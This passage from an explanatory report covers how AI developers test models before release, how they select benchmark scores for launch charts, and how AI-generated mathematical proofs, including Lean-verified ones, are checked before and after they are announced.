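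Holding a model back from customers removes only some of the risk. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, and Anthropic told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company can also still get some publicity from a model it holds back. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's October papers came from models that the public could not use.

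### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers with year-round access would depend less on the weeks before a launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most evaluators so far have tested versions of a model remotely, without seeing the developer's live internal systems. They can see how a model responds to questions, but they can't easily tell whether the developer's safeguards work. An embedded assessor works with the developer's systems and staff, and can study both the model's responses and the safeguards.

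In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

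This should help most with tests that take months to build, and it covers internal models that may never have a launch date. But the companies choose their assessors and can presumably end the arrangements, and an assessor who finds a serious problem has no power to stop a release. Both schemes are too new for anyone to know what happens when an assessor's report conflicts with a planned launch.

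### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card published three weeks after launch, like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, or six weeks after, like Grok 4's, would probably break this rule today. The law doesn't set a minimum time for testing, so a developer can give its evaluators only five days and still comply if it reports this accurately. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic recently took in every eight minutes.

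Developers that sign the EU code must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with serious risks. The 20-day figure makes the code the most specific of these rules about testing time, but it is a guideline for most evaluations, and a shorter evaluation isn't automatically a breach. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. An annual audit could reveal that a company keeps cutting its tests short, but probably only after it has released the models.

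The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, also relies on auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire their auditors a month before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

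*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In its model, companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers, and competition leads them to spend more on research than they would under a common rule. The accord doesn't restrict that choice, so the model predicts that it won't slow the race. In the model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then build a private lead. Real companies share much less, and foreign rivals would also see what they publish.

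California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to others, but not when it announces what an internal model has done. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these are not public. A company can therefore announce that an unreleased model has proved a famous theorem without publishing any safety tests of that model, then or later.

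## How benchmark scores are selected for a launch

A developer usually has far more test results than it can fit on a launch-day chart, so it chooses which benchmarks to show. It also chooses which version of the model to test, how many attempts the model gets, how much computing power and which tools it can use, and which rivals' scores to include. These choices can make the model look better than customers will find it, even when every number on the chart is correct.

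### From the test run to the chart

Suppose two models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of leading on any given test. A developer that runs 20 independent tests has about a 98% chance of leading on at least six, which is enough for a favorable launch chart. Its rival could make a similar chart from the tests it won.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company typically finishes development with several candidate versions of a model that are about equally good overall but do best on different tasks. If the company reports one candidate's score for conversation and another's for mathematics, and mentions this in a footnote, it has said nothing false, but customers can't get a model with both scores.

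A benchmark score depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. A company can truthfully report the higher figure, but the extra attempts help users only if they can tell which one is right. Another method, often called consensus, uses the most common answer from many attempts. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, but most users ask a question once and wouldn't pay for 64 attempts.

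More computing power can have a similar effect. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At the higher setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

Tools such as web search or a programming environment can also raise a score, and developers normally mention them in a footnote. Rivals' scores on the same chart may come from runs with fewer tools, fewer attempts or less effort, as Gemini 4 Carbon's coding score did in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2. A careful reader could notice these differences, but news stories that copy the chart usually leave out the footnotes.

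### What publishing only the best score adds

Every test score contains some luck. The standard error, *σ*, measures how much. If a company repeated the test many times, about two-thirds of the results would fall within *σ* of the model's true score. If the company tests *N* equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winner is probably one of the luckier variants.

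If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that all *N* of them fall below *zσ* is Φ(*z*)^*N*, where Φ(*z*) is the chance for a single error. Under this distribution, the largest error averages 1.54*σ* for 10 variants and about 2.0*σ* for 27. The table converts these averages into points for two standard errors that are realistic for a leaderboard based on users' votes.

| Variants tested | Expected gain | If *σ* = 11 points | If *σ* = 5 points |
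|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16*σ* | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0*σ* | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25*σ* | 25 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. A limit of three, which Singh and colleagues suggest, would still leave a gain of 0.85*σ* unless the company also had to publish the other two scores.

Real variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If *τ* is the spread of the variants' true scores, the best published score will exceed the average variant's true score by the same multiple (1.54 for 10 variants) of √(*σ*² + *τ*²). A share *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of that gap reflects a higher true score. If *σ* and *τ* are both 10 points, the best of 10 variants scores about 22 points above average, but only about 11 of those points would remain on a retest.

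### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from paired contests. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of them.

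Singh and colleagues studied records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also searched a sample of about 5,800 contests from early 2025 for unreleased models, and found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

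*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of the effect of luck, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model were secretly submitted to LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so the standard error was about 11 points and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a difference of this size is ordinary statistical noise. They are right, but this noise raises the reported score when a company publishes only its best result.

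The two sides disagreed much more about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the larger figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores were spread. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a spread of about 65 points, but a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies only about 27.

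LMArena's figure is the better estimate of luck alone because it simulated identical variants. It implies a *σ* of about 5 points. With only 1,000 votes, the minimum the site now requires to list a model, *σ* would be about 8.5, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 17 points.

LMArena also argues that new votes soon remove the bias. If the site pools old and new votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 selected ones would still leave 60% of the bias, and reducing it to 10% of its original size would take 27,000 new votes. Most of the publicity comes on launch day, before those votes arrive. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the operators' first reply skipped the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

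LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it did for xAI or OpenAI. If so, the arrangement was open to others, though the absence of academic labs suggests that many didn't know about it or couldn't use it.

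Private testing also gives a developer users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so human voters might respond differently.

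The operators have since changed some rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes after release. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

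### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. The launch text, which Willison (2025) reproduced, gave a second-place Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, the mid-sized model. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had optimised the experimental one for conversation.

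An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena. A week later the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Luck probably explains only a few of the thirty places between them. In the more than 2,000 contests LMArena published, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so it may also have been better in ways that had little to do with style.

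The ranking may make the released model look worse than it was. Differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, and some older systems ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when it was released. That is a respectable result, but it would have disappointed customers who expected the second-best model.

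Meta said it experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, although The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Some people also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied this.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This fits what Meta disclosed about Maverick and suggests that the practice went further. But LeCun had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details first-hand. *The Benchmark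 Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats his remark as an admission of manipulation, which is more than Meta has conceded.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with professional mathematicians. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, when no other model had passed 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

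Chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points between a first test of 180 problems and a second of 290, so it doesn't explain a gap of 15. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but the model and its computing budget had also changed. In a livestream quoted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computation on each problem than usual. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure for o3, close to what Epoch AI later measured, but news coverage focused on the higher one.

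OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had adjusted the released model to make it cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles fell similarly. The preview had scored 76% and 88%, while the released o3 scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. These explanations are believable, and customers often want cheaper models, but for nearly four months the only public o3 scores were for a model that OpenAI never sold.

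OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship and asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

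Branford and Kraft argue that this deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" and note that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Their criticism of the secrecy is fair, but access to the answers doesn't show that OpenAI used them. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that the institute couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The 10% result is weak evidence against cheating, since a model that had memorised the answers would probably have done better.

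### Grok 3's charts

In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Grok 3's top score of about 93% was a consensus over 64 attempts at each problem. OpenAI employees pointed out that the chart omitted o3-mini-high's own consensus score. Grok 3 scored below o3-mini-high when each model got a single attempt at each problem.

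Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other. His reply doesn't make xAI's comparison fairer. xAI could have fixed its chart without rerunning Grok 3, by adding one bar or removing the consensus scores.

### Scores in 2026

A benchmark can also become misleading for every developer at once. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, using tests to check each fix. Developers long reported their scores on it as a standard part of launch announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These two flaws can reinforce each other, because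 a model that remembers the original fix may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training it on the actual questions, for instance by choosing training examples that closely resemble them. Esposito and Zhang note that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests, within eighteen months. They argue that each replacement benchmark costs more to build, because fewer people can write questions that the best models can't answer. The organisations that build benchmarks receive only part of the benefit, so they tend to invest too little in keeping them accurate.

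The November 2026 launches show how much a model's ranking depends on the choice of test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, while Artificial Analysis' broader index ranked Claude Fable 5.2 higher. Both results could be right, since a model that is better at professional work can still have a lower average across a wider range of tasks.

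Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on that index on 28 October, when only selected users could run it. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 the day before Google released Carbon to everyone. Artificial Analysis also found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. A chart of scores alone would leave out the lower cost, which is Neon's main advantage.

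None of this shows that any of the three companies inflated its scores. To find out, an outside tester would have to run the same benchmark at the same settings on the version customers use, much as Epoch AI did with o3.

### What leaderboards do to the models themselves

A leaderboard may affect which skills developers work on as well as which scores they publish. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes a model in which developers divide their spending among skills such as coding and writing. Each developer tries to maximise its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by how much each skill counts, minus what it spends.

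In one example, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each is four times as efficient at improving one of them. Once both have spent one unit on their strengths, spending slightly more there would raise a developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. Spending on the weaker skill would raise it by only 1/36 per unit, so both continue to specialise. In another example, one skill counts for 65% of the result. Both developers concentrate on it, and their models end up with almost identical strengths despite being built in very different ways.

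Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with Arena scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next model tended to gain 4.8 points more in that category. This was true of 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%.

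Models from different developers still had different strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different pattern of strengths. Customers also spread their use across more developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers in use, a measure that gives more weight to popular ones, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

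Raman and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that leaderboards caused any of this. Developers could have caught up by copying published research or hiring each other's staff, and they would want to fix their models' weaknesses even if nobody published a ranking. Statistical noise can produce a similar pattern, because a score that is too low by chance tends to rise next time, though the researchers' checks suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The scores also come from the leaderboard itself, so trailing developers would appear to catch up if their models learned to write in a style voters like, even if the models hadn't become more useful.

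Selective reporting is more rewarding on a crowded leaderboard. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with identical models, four rivals fell within 17 points, or about one every four points. At that spacing, a lucky gain of 10 points would move a model up two or three places, and more if the gaps were narrower.

### Haste and marketing

Most of these choices are marketing, and a company with no rivals would still make some of them. The OpenAI charts that Babuschkin complained about, for example, showed no competitors. Testing dozens of variants also doesn't suggest haste, since a company in a hurry would test one and launch it.

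Haste tends to cause mistakes that can raise or lower a score. Al-Dahle said that Meta had released the Llama 4 models "as soon as they were ready" and that other companies' services would need several days to run them properly. Artificial Analysis at first marked some multiple-choice answers wrong because the models wrote "The best answer is A". After it corrected this, the score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, and Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. In Esposito and Zhang's equation, such mistakes mostly add to the random error *ε*, while selective reporting adds to the bias *ξ* and nearly always favours the developer.

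Competition can encourage selective reporting because leaderboards rank companies against each other. Google took the lead on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another model the next day. Singh and colleagues consider such quick changes unlikely unless the companies were testing several variants at once. They may well be right, but the dates don't show whether Google released its second model in response to OpenAI's or had already planned to release it that week.

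More time before a launch would therefore help with only some of these problems. With two extra weeks, a company could correct grading mistakes and let outsiders test the final version, but it could also try ten more variants and publish the best score.

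## How AI mathematical results are checked before and after announcement

Picking the best of many runs makes a benchmark score less trustworthy, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it. Mathematical announcements go wrong in other ways, as in October 2025, when OpenAI staff announced solutions that other people had already published. By November 2026 volunteers could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but checking that a proof is valid would not have caught the October 2025 mistake.

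### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom records which ones people have since solved. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He joked that it had just "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, followed up with ten problems "listed as open" that GPT-5 had dealt with and eleven more on which it had made partial progress, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science work, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had been open for decades, The Decoder reported.

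Sellke and another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, had prompted GPT-5 to look for lost solutions, and it found ten in old papers. Bloom objected to Weil's post because "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind taunted OpenAI, and Weil took the post down, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

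The proofs were presumably correct, since human mathematicians had written and published them. The only error was the word "unsolved", which anyone at OpenAI could have caught by checking the dates on the papers. Weil probably misread his colleagues rather than trying to mislead, because Bubeck had already said publicly where the solution to problem 339 came from. Competition can shorten the checking before an announcement, but it can also speed up the checking afterwards. In this case the correction came within days, partly because rivals had an incentive to make it.

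The exaggeration was unfortunate because the search itself was useful. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by finding forgotten papers, though in many cases the models combined existing theorems.

### First Proof

Testers can prevent a model from finding an answer in the literature by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, took ten questions from their own research and kept their solutions private until the deadline. Entrants had a week to answer the questions with AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

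OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems at midnight California time on 14 February, as the week ended. Six days later, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several more were still under review. Google DeepMind reported that its research agent, Aletheia, had solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, although the experts who assessed its answers disagreed about problem 8. If both companies were right, their systems together solved every problem except 1 and 3.

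OpenAI disclosed that its model was still in training that week. It could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like". The results therefore show what a changing model could do in a week with help from some OpenAI researchers, and do not establish that it could solve the problems alone.

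A shared deadline removes one reason to rush, because nobody gains priority by finishing early. But solving and checking must both fit into a fixed amount of time, and OpenAI did not catch its wrong answer to problem 2 before the deadline. The mistake did OpenAI little harm because the company had called the documents attempts and other people could read them.

### Outside readers before the announcement

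In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on a question that Erdős posed in 1946. Given *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+*ε*) for any *ε* above zero once *n* is large enough. Disproving this requires a single fixed *ε* and arrangements of points with more than *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs for arbitrarily large *n*. No drawing or numerical experiment can establish that, so someone has to check the argument.

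This time OpenAI first sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and it comes with a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Specialists could tell the company whether the argument worked and whether it was new, which nobody had properly checked in October. The earlier mistake still hurt OpenAI. The report that Slashdot quoted reminded readers of Weil's post near the beginning, seven months after he had deleted it.

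It takes time to find people to check a proof privately before it is announced, and they may tell others about it. In a close race, a developer might worry that the news would reach a rival. This worry should be weaker for a problem that has been unsolved for 80 years than for one that several teams are known to be working on, though a company with a strong internal model may suspect that its rivals have one too.

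By the summer OpenAI had added computer checking. On 1 August it published ten results, each with a proof in Lean, in a 249-page document. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says each one resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, with a write-up and a Lean version.

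### 722 manuscripts at once

Outside mathematicians can read one proof before an announcement much more easily than several hundred. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model*, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a group of papers. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The two exceptions to the standard procedure were a result about the Riemann zeta function, where a person had edited the write-up for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

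Publishing the number of problems attempted was good practice because it lets readers estimate how strict the checking had to be. If about 3,600 attempts failed and OpenAI's checks wrongly passed 1% of them, 36 incorrect results would have been published. To let through only three, the checks could miss no more than one failure in 1,200. That is easier if most failed attempts end without a claimed proof, and much harder if they tend to end with a plausible but wrong one.

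Only some of the papers came with Lean code. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number at 162 two days after the release. That is 22% of the manuscripts, or up to 44% of the groups if each formal proof belonged to a different group, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. Buzzard counted roughly 290 results with Lean code in November. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, which probably explains most of the increase.

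OpenAI also warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. Some did, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One sign error accounted for all three withdrawals, so the papers presumably relied on each other or on the same calculation.

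Three errors among about 560 papers without Lean code is a rate of about 0.5%. This is a minimum, because hardly anyone can have read those papers closely in a day. If readers had properly examined a tenth of them by then, and the rest contained errors at the same rate, about 30 papers would be wrong in total. Constantin said that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that OpenAI had checked all the results properly.

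OpenAI made later corrections easy to follow by keeping every earlier version of a paper public, with its own citation details. Publishing unfinished work with a clear warning and a public record of changes is quite different from announcing a result as certain and then deleting the post. But the company also secured a publication date for 372 groups of results in one afternoon, while other people had to do much of the work of reading them.

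The Association for Human Mathematics objected to this the next day. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), it wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and accused OpenAI of ignoring its advisers, who had asked companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. A doctoral student who finds her thesis problem on the list can't easily ignore the papers, because she needs to know whether the proof is right before she can decide what to do with the next two years.

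By 24 October, four mathematicians were inviting students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explained in *oai-math-revised* that the original versions can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. OpenAI had said it would pay for workshops and conferences on such results, but a workshop helps people work through a few major theorems rather than correct hundreds of bibliographies.

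### What a Lean check settles

A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error. Other mistakes need other kinds of checking.

| Possible fault | Example | Would Lean catch it? | Who could |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step in the argument is wrong | The three papers withdrawn in October 2026 | Yes | Expert readers, more slowly |
| Someone had already solved the problem | The Erdős claim of October 2025 | No | Anyone who searches the literature well |
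| The formal theorem is weaker than the announced one | The first version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem | No | Experts who compare the definitions |
| The write-up omits earlier work | OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | No | People who know the field's history |
| The announcement understates human help | No confirmed case among these results | No | Someone with the developer's records |

The Riemann hypothesis shows how well the method works when the formal statement is not in doubt. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released his proof with a four-page note and no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and a referee reading 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to finish.

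Nobody had to read any of that to learn whether the theorem was true. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is short. For every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. These negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so the statement excludes 1 too. Loeffler and Stoll had published their account of the formal statement sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could suspect Alpöge or Claude of choosing a convenient version.

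A 17-million-line library could still define its own zeta function, with a slightly different meaning, and prove a theorem about that function instead. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement alone in a separate file, using only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the final theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. After that, readers didn't need to interpret the library's other definitions to know what the final theorem meant.

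The volunteers also guarded against sabotage and software faults. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a hostile author could in principle interfere with the checking software. To prevent this, the volunteers exported the proof as inert data and ran several checkers on it, some written by outsiders in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file. The remaining doubts, such as whether set theory is consistent, apply to nearly all of mathematics.

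Human proofs are also checked faster now. At about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which had not been checked by computer. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A developer could run the same kind of search on its own papers before publishing them, and it would take very little time.

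It is unclear whether competition affected the date of the Riemann announcement. Alpöge wrote that its timing was "subject to a constraint to respect" and that he had discussed this with Anthropic's leadership. The phrase could refer to a rival, the company's stock market listing or something else. But because outsiders could verify the proof in a day, an early release would have done little harm to accuracy.

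### A theorem that was a bit too weak

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory took much longer to assess, although a computer had checked it too. Physicists use the theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Doing so is about half of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a proof in late October 2026, and a committee of five experts agreed to review it. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten.

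*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 3 November the committee was still checking whether the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI had picked one formal theorem to represent its claim. Douglas and colleagues explained later that month that the first version of this theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory.

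Suppose, for example, that a theorem says only that there is a quantum theory with certain symmetries. A much simpler theory, in which particles never interact, might satisfy it. Lean would accept a correct proof, but the theorem would not answer the physicists' question. This is harder to notice than a false statement like the one in Buzzard's Fermat example, because a weak statement may be quite easy to prove, while a false one has no proof.

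The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. So the announced result was right, but the evidence first offered for it was not quite enough. A developer in a hurry could easily make this mistake honestly, since its model has completed a proof that passed the computer check, and only a careful comparison of definitions would show that something is missing.

The Riemann proof avoided the problem because independent mathematicians had written the formal statement long before. Google DeepMind maintains *Formal Conjectures*, a library of formal statements of many open problems. It asks contributors to report and fix "misformalisations", statements that don't match the original problem, so experts evidently make this mistake fairly often. It is better to find such errors before anyone has a proof, when no company's announcement depends on the answer.

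While the committee worked, outsiders could not check the proof. Mathematicians pressed the committee to release it. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean version might come out the following week, but that the 1,147-page written version would come later. The Lean code appeared on 10 November with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The committee released everything else it had on 25 November.

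In its statement that day, the committee defended the delay. It had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and it thought it should check the material before distributing it. It had found a weak theorem and missing credit, so it argued that a short, fixed hold would let people read a proof together with an account of what the proof establishes. But it accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and said it would release material without delay until physicists had discussed the matter openly. It marked the new material as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

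The committee's first argument is reasonable, but a hold works badly once the result has been announced. OpenAI had already received the publicity, and other researchers could not compare its proof with their own. The committee says it has received several submissions of other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. The researchers who submitted it were free to publish, but for two weeks or more they could not tell how much of it overlapped with OpenAI's. A private review would be fairer before the announcement, as OpenAI arranged in May.

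### Why Lean makes credit easier to forget

Douglas and colleagues also concluded that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Their statement doesn't accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, and a formal proof makes this kind of omission easy. In an ordinary paper, an author who relies on someone else's theorem has to cite it or leave a gap in the argument. Lean doesn't accept a citation in place of a proof, so the model has to find the theorem in a library such as Mathlib or prove it again in its own code. The resulting proof has no gap, even if it never mentions whose theorem it was.

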